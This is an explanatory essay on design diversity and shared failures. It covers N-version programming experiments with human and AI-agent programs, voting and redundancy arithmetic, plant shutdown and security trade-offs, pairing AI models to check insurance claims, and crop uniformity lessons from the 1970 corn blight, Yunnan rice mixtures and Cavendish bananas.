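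One puzzle, 3n+1, asks for the longest of certain number sequences that start between two given integers. About 43% of the human-written programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, which is exactly the number of inputs in which the first integer is larger than the second. Many programmers had most likely assumed that the smaller number would come first. These inputs are a clear example of the difficult inputs Eckhardt and Lee described, on which programmers who had never met made the same mistake.

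Smaller open-weight models, which the researchers ran themselves, did poorly on the same 3,725 inputs. The commercial models, which included versions of Gemini and GPT-5, failed on them only about 2.5% of the time. As a result, pairing a human-written program with a model-written one often worked better than pairing two programs from the same source.

The table gives the improvement from pairing programs at a fixed level of single-program reliability. Almeida and colleagues reached each level by discarding the least reliable programs until the average reliability of the rest matched it. Factovisors is a puzzle about whether one number divides the factorial of another.

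| Pair | 3n+1, each program failing on 1 input in 10,000 | Factovisors, each program failing on 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times better | 212 times better |
| Two model programs | 3,345 times better | 119 times better |
| One of each | 6,342 times better | 407 times better |
| Independence | 10,000 times better | 100,000 times better |

The improvements are large because most programs left in these pools have no faults, so a faulty program usually gets a faultless partner. But they are mostly smaller than independent failures would give, and much smaller for Factovisors. In some pools for 3n+1, the mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

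Almeida and colleagues warn that these figures become unreliable when few faulty programs remain, because a single kind of fault can then determine the result. Pairing a weak model's program with a human's can also produce a misleading ratio. At one point in 3n+1, such pairs were 2.9 million times better than the average single program, but nearly all of their reliability came from the human program.

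Using different languages helped both people and models. Pairing C with C++ helped little, while pairing C++ with Java or Pascal helped more. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the models' programs more varied, but fewer of them worked. For the Factovisors problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature did not affect how well a model's program complemented a human one.

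The puzzles are short and have been online for many years, along with people's solutions, so some models had probably seen them in training. That could explain why the commercial models avoided the trap in 3n+1. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model and a person would make different mistakes on a new and much larger program.

### The interceptor experiment with coding agents

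Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI agents, programs in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. They gave the original specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). They combined 23 underlying models with three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) and made one attempt with each of the 69 combinations. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Most of the other attempts either did not produce the required program or produced one that crashed immediately.

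All 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, compared with six of the students' 27 programs. If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 115 inputs on which two or more fail, but Ron and colleagues counted 429 such inputs.

The programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence would predict, compared with ten times in 1986, but the lower ratio is partly an artefact of one unreliable program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and by chance alone its failures would coincide with other programs' failures about 85 times, roughly three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences. The 17 Rust programs had 419 coincidences, where independence would give about 5, and the 13 Pascal programs also had 419, where independence would give about 3.

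The repeated figure probably comes from a single shared mistake. The number of perfectly matched pairs that Ron and colleagues report implies that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Four of the 16 were written in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust, and they came from more than one agent system.

The mistake is in two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but the faulty programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle over 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger, sometimes much larger.

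A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle, which passes through all three, has a radius of 13. A program that checks whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 6 should return yes, but it returns no if it uses the circumcircle. For most inputs, using the circumcircle gives the same result as using the smallest enclosing circle, so the mistake affected only 419 inputs in a million. A program with this fault has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

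The agents came from different companies, and the languages had little in common, but neither difference mattered much. The circumcircle has a standard formula that appears in many textbooks and programs, and it is a tempting shortcut for a question about three points and a circle. The agents' training data very likely overlapped, which could have made them more likely to take the shortcut, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the problem. All 11 Codex programs in the main experiment gave correct results on all million inputs, so the problem was not too hard to solve.

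Other agents made an error much like the one four students made in 1986. Some programs built with a Gemini model measured the angle on the other side of the corner and adjusted the threshold to match. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the limited-precision comparison function gave different answers in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues attribute this error to ambiguity in the specification, and they trace most of the shared errors to places where the specification is hard or unclear. That explanation is less convincing for the circle error, which was far more common, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one correct answer.

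### Voting among programs with shared faults

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Part of the drop in failures comes from outvoting the one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting also removed the rare mistakes of individual programs, but it could not remove the one that many programs shared. About a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the sixteen programs with the same failures, and in those groups the wrong answer wins the vote on all 419 inputs.

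Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming contest problems, with five attempts for each combination of language and prompting style. They excluded programs that failed basic tests, then compared the number of tests that each pair of the remaining faulty programs both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is one (4 × 5/20). On average, about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

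Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three programs and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

The choice of models mattered most. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and votes among them achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Pairs of weaker models did much worse. Yet no mixture was more reliable than the best model alone, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. Votes that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97.

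Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem was to decide whether values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 programs for this problem made the same error, even though they had 16 different patterns of failed tests. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of examining its layout. A developer who judged the programs' independence only from the lists of failed tests would have overestimated it.

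The choice of problems probably made failures more correlated than they would be in ordinary work. Nogueira and colleagues dropped the problems that nearly every model solved and those that most couldn't, leaving ones on which models make mistakes often enough to compare. The twelve models didn't include the largest available, and the stronger ones among them had more distinctive failures. Mixing better models may therefore help more, or those models may make so few mistakes that voting would correct little.

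The table compares the gain from voting in three experiments with human programmers and one with AI agents. Knight and Leveson collected the figures for the human programmers.

| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, vote of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 1983 | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
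| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | 18 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Kelly ran his programs on only 100 inputs, and may have chosen difficult ones, so his rates are not comparable with the others. The NASA figure is also uncertain, since Bishop cites an estimate of a fourfold reduction for the same experiment. If the 27 students' programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on about one input in a million rather than 40. Even so, an eighteenfold reduction would be worth having in many systems.

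In the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of the groups of three versions corrected every failure, depending on the operating mode, but about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. A developer who builds only three versions can't tell from the average across groups how well its group will correct failures.

A fair evaluation would also compare building extra versions with spending the same money on testing one program. Knight and Leveson complained that hardly any of the early experiments had done this. AI agents make extra versions much cheaper, but someone still has to check and maintain them. If one program is known to be the best, as GPT-OSS's programs were on average in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, using it alone may be better than letting weaker ones outvote it.

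A developer often doesn't know which program is best. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the 27 programs that never failed and the one that failed 10,469 times had all passed the same 200 tests. To have a 95% chance of catching the circumcircle mistake, testers would need about 7,000 random inputs, along with the correct answer to each.

Diverse versions can substitute for those answers. Testers can run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, a method called back-to-back testing. When researchers reran the reactor project that Bishop describes, this method found 31 of 33 faults. If a tester had compared one of the sixteen faulty interceptor programs with a Codex program, the two would have disagreed on all 419 inputs, and the tester could have corrected the mistake before anyone relied on the program. Comparing two of the sixteen with each other would not have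 revealed the mistake, because they would have agreed on all one million inputs.

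## When a second design helps and when it adds risk

Adding a second program of a different design makes a system safer if the two are connected so that either can do the job alone, because the system then fails only when both fail. It adds risk if the job needs both, because the system then fails when either does.

### Either one, both, or two out of three

Suppose a design fault makes a component fail with probability *p* = 1% on each demand. Reliability engineers call a system parallel if it works when any one component works, and series if it needs every component to work. If a system has *n* different components that each fail with probability *p*, independently of the others, a parallel system fails with probability *p*ⁿ and a series system with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

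Voting lies between the two. An *m*-out-of-*n* system works if at least *m* of its *n* components work, so it fails when *n* − *m* + 1 or more of them fail. A two-out-of-three system fails if exactly two components fail, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three fail, with probability *p*³, for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of failure on a demand |
|---|---|---|
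| Two identical components, however connected | *p* | 1% |
| Two different components, either suffices | *p*² | 0.01% |
| The same, with a beta factor *β* of 10% | *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² | 0.11% |
| Two different components, both must work | 1 − (1 − *p*)² | 1.99% |
| Three different components, two must work | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.03% |

Identical components fail on the same demands, so it makes no difference whether the system needs one of them or both. With a beta factor of 10%, meaning that 10% of each component's failures also affect the other, the pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if the failures were independent, but only about a ninth as often as a single component.

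For any two components, the chance that both fail and the chance that at least one fails add up to the sum of their separate failure probabilities, which here is 2%. If the components are identical and always fail together, both chances are 1%. If they fail independently, the chances are 0.01% and 1.99%. Diversity therefore spreads the same component failures over more demands, which helps a system that can run on one component and hurts a system that needs both. With a beta factor of 10%, shared faults reduce the failure rate of a system that needs both from 1.99% of demands to 1.89%.

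### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A chemical plant's shutdown system can fail to stop the process in an emergency, or it can stop the process when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other, both open in normal operation. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the pair is a parallel system for emergency shutdown but a series system for avoiding spurious trips, which requires both valves to stay open.

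If a system shuts down only when at least *m* of its *n* components call for it, it misses an emergency when *n* − *m* + 1 components fail to detect it, and shuts down unnecessarily when *m* components raise a false alarm. Raising *m* makes false shutdowns rarer and missed emergencies more common. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, illustrated the tradeoff with these figures.

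| Components that must call for a shutdown | Chance of failing to act on a demand | False shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.013% | 0.02 |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.04% | 0.0003 |

A one-out-of-two system fails to act on 0.013% of demands rather than 0.01% because hidden faults build up between tests. The chance that a component has a hidden fault rises steadily from zero to 2% before the next test. That chance averages 1%, but its square, the chance that both components have a fault, averages 0.013%. Eckhardt and Lee identified the same effect in software, where the chance of failure varies with the difficulty of the input rather than the time since the last test.

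A two-out-of-three system is far better than a single component at both acting in an emergency and avoiding false shutdowns, which explains its popularity. According to PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, it is still no better than a one-out-of-two system at acting in an emergency, or than a two-out-of-two system at avoiding false shutdowns. It also tolerates one component failing in either direction, though with less margin until someone repairs it. According to the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a unit stuck in the "shut down" position leaves a one-out-of-two system, and a unit that can no longer signal a shutdown leaves a two-out-of-two system.

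Shared failures also change these numbers. When a shutdown needs at least two components, independent false alarms rarely coincide, so Ye's simplified formula leaves them out and multiplies the beta factor by one component's false alarm rate. With a beta factor of 10%, both two of two and two of three would have about 0.001 false shutdowns a year, ten times the table's figure for two of two.

False shutdowns can also make a plant less safe. Ye notes that operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, and that every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. If a plant adds a second shutdown system to catch more emergencies, its operators could therefore end up switching both off.

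Designers can also connect two versions so that the system stops whenever they disagree. The pair is then unsafe only if both versions are wrong, which Bishop calculates can be up to three times less likely than two of three versions being wrong. But with *p* at 1%, the pair would stop on 1.98% of demands. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, call a system reliable when its output is correct, and safe when its output is either correct or flagged as untrustworthy. A single component is 99% reliable and 99% safe. The pair raises safety to 99.99% but lowers reliability to 98.01%, which suits a reactor that can shut down but not an aircraft in flight.

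### Attackers who need one way in and attackers who need several

Variety helps an attacker who needs to defeat only one component, and hinders one who has to defeat most or all of them. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) studies a motor controller open to both kinds of attack. Three channels carry encrypted sensor readings from the motor to the controller, which acts on a reading when at least two channels agree on it. An attacker can learn the readings by breaking one channel but must break two to forge them.

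The designer can buy the encryption for all three channels from one supplier or from several. In this example, each product has a 1% chance of containing a disastrous flaw that the attacker knows about.

| Encryption products in the three channels | Attacker can read the data | Attacker can forge the data |
|---|---|---|
| One product in all three | 1% | 1% |
| Two products, one of them used twice | 1.99% | 1% |
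| Three products | 2.97% | 0.03% |

Using two products is the worst choice. It nearly doubles the chance of a leak, and it doesn't reduce forgery, because an attacker who breaks the product used in two channels controls the majority.

Gashi and colleagues calculate that when flaws are rare, using three products is worthwhile if forgery does more than about twice as much harm as a leak. If three of the seven products on the market are flawed, forgery has to do more than eight times as much harm. If more than half are flawed, buying three products makes forgery more likely as well, since most of the three will probably be flawed. They still expect diversity to be the better choice for most such controllers, because forged commands can cause expensive accidents.

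Varying the keys, by contrast, doesn't add this risk. Suppose all three channels use the same encryption product with different keys, and an attacker has to find keys by trial and error. An attacker with enough computing power for a 20% chance of finding one key has only a 2% chance of finding two, and still only a 20% chance of reading a channel. The extra keys don't make reading easier, because every guess at one key uses computing power that could have gone to another. A flaw in a product, however, takes almost no effort to exploit once the attacker knows about it, so each additional product gives the attacker another chance to get in.

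Running different software on the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to the right place to look up an address, can help or add risk depending on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that if each server has a separate password, an attacker who has to guess them needs about 13 times as much effort to break into all the servers as to break into one. If all the servers have the same back door, breaking into all of them takes little extra effort, and different software would help. But if an attacker can corrupt one server in a way that subverts the rest, the servers form a series system, and different software gives the attacker more products to search for a hole. Blockchain designers face a similar choice when they decide what share of validators, the computers that check transactions, must agree.

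### The voter and the other parts that every version shares

Different versions still depend on some common parts. A two-out-of-three system needs a voter to compare the answers, and the system fails whenever the voter does. If the voter fails on 0.1% of demands, the whole system fails on about 0.13%, roughly four times as often as it would with a perfect voter. If the voter is as unreliable as one of the versions (1%), the system fails on about 1.03% of demands, which is slightly worse than a single version. According to *N Version Programming* (2009), running the voter on a processor that also runs one of the versions creates a single point of failure.

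Ye describes a shutdown system with three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, and two valves, either of which is enough. One computer connects the sensors to the valves. If each part failed independently on 1% of demands, the sensors would cause a failure on 0.03% of demands, the valves on 0.01% and the computer on 1%. The three sensors and two valves are worth buying only if the computer is far more reliable than they are.

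A backup on standby needs switch-over logic to detect that the main component has failed and start the backup. If this logic fails 5% of the time, a pair that would otherwise fail on 0.01% of demands fails on 0.06%. Some failures are also hard to detect. A hospital's monitoring software can easily detect that a triage model has stopped responding, but if the model ranks a patient on beta blockers too low, the score looks normal and the standby never starts. Switch-over and comparison circuits rarely operate in normal use, so they can also stay broken for a long time before anyone notices. Hitt and Mulcare describe pre-flight tests that find such faults by forcing comparators to trip.

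Each additional version also needs its own interface to the rest of the system, which someone has to write, test and keep up to date. This work grows with the number of versions. Language models have made code less expensive to produce, which has led people to experiment again with many versions of one specification, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

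### Correct versions that disagree

A voter works best when every correct version gives exactly the same answer. Under the definition used by IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, a set of N-version programs fails if no majority exists, which can happen even when every program is correct. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when programs make decisions by comparing calculated numbers, nobody can guarantee that they will decide alike, because computers round numbers and different methods round differently. One program might calculate a pressure of 47.9999 bar and another 48.0001. Both are accurate enough, but if the rule is to act at 48 bar, the programs take different branches and may produce completely different outputs.

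Voting on each output separately can be worse than having no majority. Suppose an emergency generator can power any two of three pumps but not all three, and three control programs each make a valid choice. One chooses pumps A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. Each pump gets two votes, so the voter turns on all three and overloads the generator. Bishop gives a similar warning about railway signalling, where stopping either of two trains may be correct, but the programs have to agree on which one.

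To prevent this, designers can add cross-check points, where the programs compare intermediate results and adopt a common value before they decide. But each point requires all the programs to calculate the same intermediate result, which leaves the teams less freedom to work differently. Some systems can do without cross-check points. A reactor protection system reads new data continuously, so a disagreement between two programs in a borderline case only delays the shutdown slightly. Canada's CANDU reactors avoid voting between versions because their two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

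For continuous signals, aircraft designers often use the middle of three values and treat small differences as normal. Hitt and Mulcare describe a comparator that declares a channel faulty if it stays too far from the middle value for a set number of samples. Tight limits cause healthy channels to be disconnected, as happened to all three primary flight computers of an Airbus A330 landing in Taipei in 2020, while loose limits can let a bad signal affect the aircraft for longer. Designers have to choose these limits for each application, and giving the channels different designs makes the choice harder because correct channels then differ more.

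### Chains of AI agents and models that check each other

AI services can use several vendors in either of these ways. An insurer might handle claims with four AI agents in a row, which read the claim, look up the policy, decide and pay. If each comes from a different vendor and makes independent mistakes on 1% of claims, something goes wrong on 3.9% of claims. If one vendor supplied all four at the same error rate, the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, because the agents do different jobs and a fault that affects reading may not affect paying.

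The chain is also more exposed to outages. With vendors as reliable as those in the hospital example, it stops about once in thirteen years rather than once in fifty. An outage at one of the four hospital suppliers affected only a quarter of the hospitals, but an outage anywhere in the chain stops every claim. An attacker also has more possible targets if taking over any one agent is enough to get a false claim paid.

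The insurer could instead have two models from different vendors judge each claim separately and pay only if both approve. Suppose each model wrongly approves 1% of bad claims and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, and the insurer receives 100,000 good claims and 10,000 bad ones. One model alone would pay 100 bad claims and refuse 1,000 good ones. If the errors are independent, the pair would pay about one bad claim and refuse 1,990 good ones. If the models share 10% of their errors (a beta factor of 10%), the pair would pay about 11 bad claims, and models from different companies may well share more than 10%. The insurer also needs staff to review the refusals, and a second model that sees the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

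The best partner for a model isn't necessarily the next best model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer network, and it applies equally to detecting fraud. Suppose 90% of bad claims are exaggerated and 10% contain forged documents. Three models miss these proportions:

| Model | Exaggerated claims missed | Forged documents missed | All bad claims missed |
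|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 28% |

If the models' errors are independent within each type of claim, A and B together miss 2.5% of bad claims, while A and C miss 0.8%. Even if the errors overlap as much as possible within each type, A and C miss no more than 1.9%. The insurer can learn this only by testing each model on each type of claim. Averages would make C look like a poor choice, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages.

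Comparing verdicts is simple when the answer is "approve" or "reject", but two correct summaries of a patient's history will rarely match word for word. A hospital could ask a third model whether they mean the same thing, but that model is then a shared part, like the voter. Suppose each summariser is independently wrong on 1% of patients, and the hospital uses the first one's summary whenever the third model detects no disagreement. If the third model misses one disagreement in ten, the hospital uses a wrong summary for about 0.11% of patients instead of 0.01%, about the same increase as a beta factor of 10% would cause. The hospital can avoid part of this problem by having the models fill in fixed fields, such as a list of current medicines, which ordinary software can compare.

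The insurer can also keep its chain and put the second model only where a mistake costs most, at the decision to pay. Both models would then have to work from the original claim. If they both relied on data the first agent extracted, a misread amount or a successful attack on that agent would mislead them both.

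## What uniform crops show

Farmers have long experience with uniform crops. A farmer who plants one variety gets plants that ripen together, so a combine can harvest the whole field in one pass. The plants need fertiliser and pesticide at the same time and dose, and millers prefer grain that behaves the same in every batch. Above all, the farmer can pick the best variety on the market and plant nothing else. According to the US National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), improved varieties produced about half of the growth in US yields of four major crops over 30 to 50 years.

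### How variety slows a disease

Suppose each infected plant in a field of one susceptible variety infects three more every week. One infected plant then leads to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new infections in the tenth week. If the farmer mixes in an equal number of resistant plants, half the spores land on plants they can't infect, and each infected plant infects only 1.5 others. The tenth week then brings about 58 new infections. Halving the share of susceptible plants cuts that week's new infections roughly a thousandfold because the reduction compounds every week. If only a quarter of the plants are susceptible, each infection leads to 0.75 new ones and the outbreak dies out.

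Real fields gain less than this, because an epidemic slows anyway once it runs out of healthy plants, and many spores land on the plant that produced them or on its neighbours. The planting pattern therefore matters. If the farmer plants the two varieties in separate halves of the field, most spores in the susceptible half will still land on susceptible plants.

Genetic variety protects plants from a disease only if some of them resist it. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus destroyed nearly all of them because they shared a weakness to it. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual.

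### The corn blight of 1970

To make hybrid maize seed, a company has to stop one parent line from pollinating itself. Seed companies used to pay workers to pull off the tassels, which produce the pollen. In the 1960s they turned to Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its mother. Plants with the Texas type produce no viable pollen, so nobody has to pull their tassels. Other kinds of male sterility existed, but this one did not break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that it was in 85% to 90% of US maize by 1970.

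The sterility comes from a single mitochondrial gene. The same gene makes the plant sensitive to toxins from certain fungi (*Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*). One of these fungi causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease in the United States. A new strain of this fungus, race T, produced such a toxin. According to Bruns (2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*), race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the US Corn Belt in 1969.

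Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, noticed the symptoms in the autumn of 1969, when the next year's seed was already in storage. The following spring, he warned that although the hybrids came from many inbred lines, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". Race T spread through the southeastern states between February and June 1970 and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

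Bauer reports that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, but severe drought in some areas caused part of the shortfall. Pataky (2020), another Illinois plant pathologist, estimates the lost yield at more than $1 billion and blames the blight for most of a 16% drop in yield from the year before. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012), a post on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, compared each county's yield with its trend and found heavy losses in the southeast but stable or higher yields in the north and west. *Blight is right* (2012), on the same blog, notes that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 pushed national yields further below trend than the blight did.

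Farmers in 1970 could buy many hybrids under different brand names, but most of them contained the Texas cytoplasm, which made them vulnerable to race T. The usual way of measuring concentration would not have revealed this shared weakness. Six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71% of the maize land, a share high enough to worry the National Research Council. But race T could have attacked every field even if breeders had used sixty lines in equal shares, as long as all of them had the Texas cytoplasm. The seed company Pioneer had one new hybrid that it had not converted to the Texas type. A Pioneer researcher gave his father enough of the seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana, and the field stood out so much that farmers drove long distances to see it.

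Seed companies fixed the problem by returning to normal cytoplasm and pulling the tassels again, but growing new seed takes a season. For 1971, they had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the crop. Farmers still harvested record yields that year, which Bauer credits mainly to cool, dry weather that held the fungus back. By the 1972 planting season the seed supply had changed over, and yields that year were 10% above the previous record, according to Pataky.

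*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the textbook view that seed companies made a grievous error. It presents the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology, and says researchers resolved the epidemic quickly. Bauer agrees that nobody knew about the susceptibility when breeders adopted the cytoplasm. This is a good defence of using the cytoplasm, but a weaker one of putting it into nearly nine tenths of the crop, because seed companies could have limited that share without knowing which disease would exploit it.

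### Warnings, reserves and a second epidemic

In 1972, the National Research Council committee report *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* concluded that US farm crops were genetically vulnerable. It recommended that farmers grow a larger number of varieties widely, that breeders widen the varieties' genetic base, and that the government collect and store more of the world's seed (*Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*).

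The committee also warned that much of the country's dry bean crop had a dangerously small genetic base. Adams, who helped write its report, later built an index from the genetic similarity of the varieties in each state and the area planted to each. Pinto beans ranked as the type most at risk. Within five growing seasons, a rust fungus struck the pinto beans of Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk, and yields in the region fell by 25% to 50% in 1981 and 1982. Most pinto bean farmers had kept planting susceptible varieties until then.

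In a 1981 survey, 5% of maize breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem and 64% said it was not. The share of land under the six leading inbred lines had fallen from 71% to 43%, but the breeders' confidence rested more on how quickly they could change varieties. They replaced varieties every few years, watched for early signs of disease, kept many advanced lines in reserve and could bring in seed from anywhere. The 1970 epidemic partly supports their view, since it lasted only one season, but the weather gave them an extra year to respond.

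### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The fungal disease blast destroyed about 32% of the glutinous (sticky) rice in China's Yunnan province, according to a United Nations University summary. Youyong Zhu and his colleagues worked with farmers to plant rows of tall, susceptible glutinous rice among rows of resistant hybrid rice. Farmers planted these mixtures in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept some plots of a single variety for comparison.

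Fan, Mundt and colleagues reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) that blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots. The susceptible varieties also yielded 89% more, though this figure does not apply to the whole field. Farmers had stopped spraying fungicide by the end of the second year.

Less disease was probably not the only reason for the higher yield. The tall plants may also have caught more light, according to ECHOcommunity, a network for small-scale farmers. In 2001, Sichuan province tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares during a drought, when there was little blast. The mixtures still produced 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare more than hybrid rice alone, Rice Today reported, and their glutinous rice stayed upright after a rainstorm that flattened glutinous rice elsewhere.

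Not every pair of varieties in the Yunnan study controlled blast. Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023) call the effect of mixtures in the field "highly variable and often unpredictable" in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*. One reason is that a plant's susceptibility can depend on which variety grows next to it.

Yunnan's farmers also harvested by hand, which made it easy to separate the two kinds of rice. Growers with combine harvesters need varieties that they can cut and sell together. Some wheat farmers in the US Pacific Northwest do this, according to the campaign group PANNA.

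### Replacing one uniform banana with another

Growers multiply bananas from cuttings, so all plants of a variety are genetic copies of one another. In the mid-20th century, most exported bananas were of one variety, Gros Michel. Race 1 of a soil fungus that causes Fusarium wilt ruined that trade, and in the 1960s the industry switched to Cavendish, a variety resistant to Race 1. Cavendish now makes up about half of world production and 95% of international trade, according to *Identifying bacterial and fungal communities associated with Fusarium-wilt*.

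Another strain, tropical race 4, kills Cavendish bananas, and more than 27 countries have reported it. It has reduced production in southern China, and large-scale growers have expanded in neighbouring countries (*The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4*). It has also reached Colombia, Peru and Venezuela, in the region that supplies about 60% of the world's banana exports. *Optimization of a CRISPR-Cas9 in vitro protocol for targeting the SIX9 gene* cites a projection that the strain will affect 17% of the world's banana area by 2040, causing the loss of 36 million tonnes of fruit.

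The industry has no obvious successor to Cavendish. Edible bananas are seedless and sterile, which makes breeding slow (*Banana breeding by genome design*). Planting a mixture of varieties would give limited protection, because tropical race 4 can infect about 60% of existing ones. The mixture would have to include resistant varieties that survive shipping and that shoppers will buy.

### The portfolio effect and its floor

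Planting several varieties can also steady the total harvest, even if it doesn't slow disease, because a bad year for one variety may be a normal year for another. This is called the portfolio effect, after the way investors spread their money over many shares.

Suppose a farmer divides the land equally among *n* varieties. Each variety's yield has a variance of *σ*² from year to year, and the yields of any two have a correlation of *r*, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the sum of the yields has *n* terms of *σ*², one for each variety, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rσ*², one for each ordered pair. The farm's yield per hectare is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*²:

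Variance of the farm's yield = *σ*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*rσ*² = *σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same. So if *r* is positive, the variance never falls below *rσ*², however many varieties the farmer plants. The table shows the typical swing (the standard deviation) in yield when a single variety's is 20%.

| Number of varieties | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.81 |
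|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 15.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 18% |

Planting more varieties does not change the average yield if they are all equally good, and lowers it if the farmer has to add worse ones. How closely losses are correlated across varieties depends on the cause. A drought hurts every variety in the region, so extra varieties do little against it. For race T of the southern corn leaf blight fungus, the correlation between losses in any two hybrids with the Texas cytoplasm was close to 1, so a farmer who planted ten such brands had almost as much risk as one who planted a single brand.

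The same formula applies to the thousand hospitals and their triage suppliers, where each supplier has a one-in-fifty chance of an outage in a year. The average is 20 hospital outages a year, however the hospitals are divided among suppliers. The standard deviation is 140 hospitals with one supplier and 70 with four independent suppliers. If the suppliers' outages have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation is 93 with four suppliers and stays above 70 even with a hundred.

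### What carries over to software and AI

Hooker's team understood the blight in the spring of 1970, but nobody could change the maize that was already in the ground. Software users can often act much faster, as airlines did when they replaced the suspect Airbus software within days. Uniformity is therefore less dangerous in software than in crops when a good replacement exists and people notice the fault quickly. But a supplier that hosts an AI model can send a bad update to every customer at once, whereas Race T took about six months to travel from Florida to Ontario. A fault in what a model learned may also have no quick correction, and its users are then closer to the position of farmers whose crop is already planted.

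Pathogens evolve without aim, and race T flourished because its mutation happened to match a gene in most of the crop. Human attackers also benefit from common targets, but they choose what to attack, and a well-funded group can prepare separate attacks on two products. Variety therefore probably delays such a group less than it delays a fungus. An attacker can also keep a flaw secret until exploiting it would do the most damage, whereas race T appeared in scattered fields a year before the epidemic.

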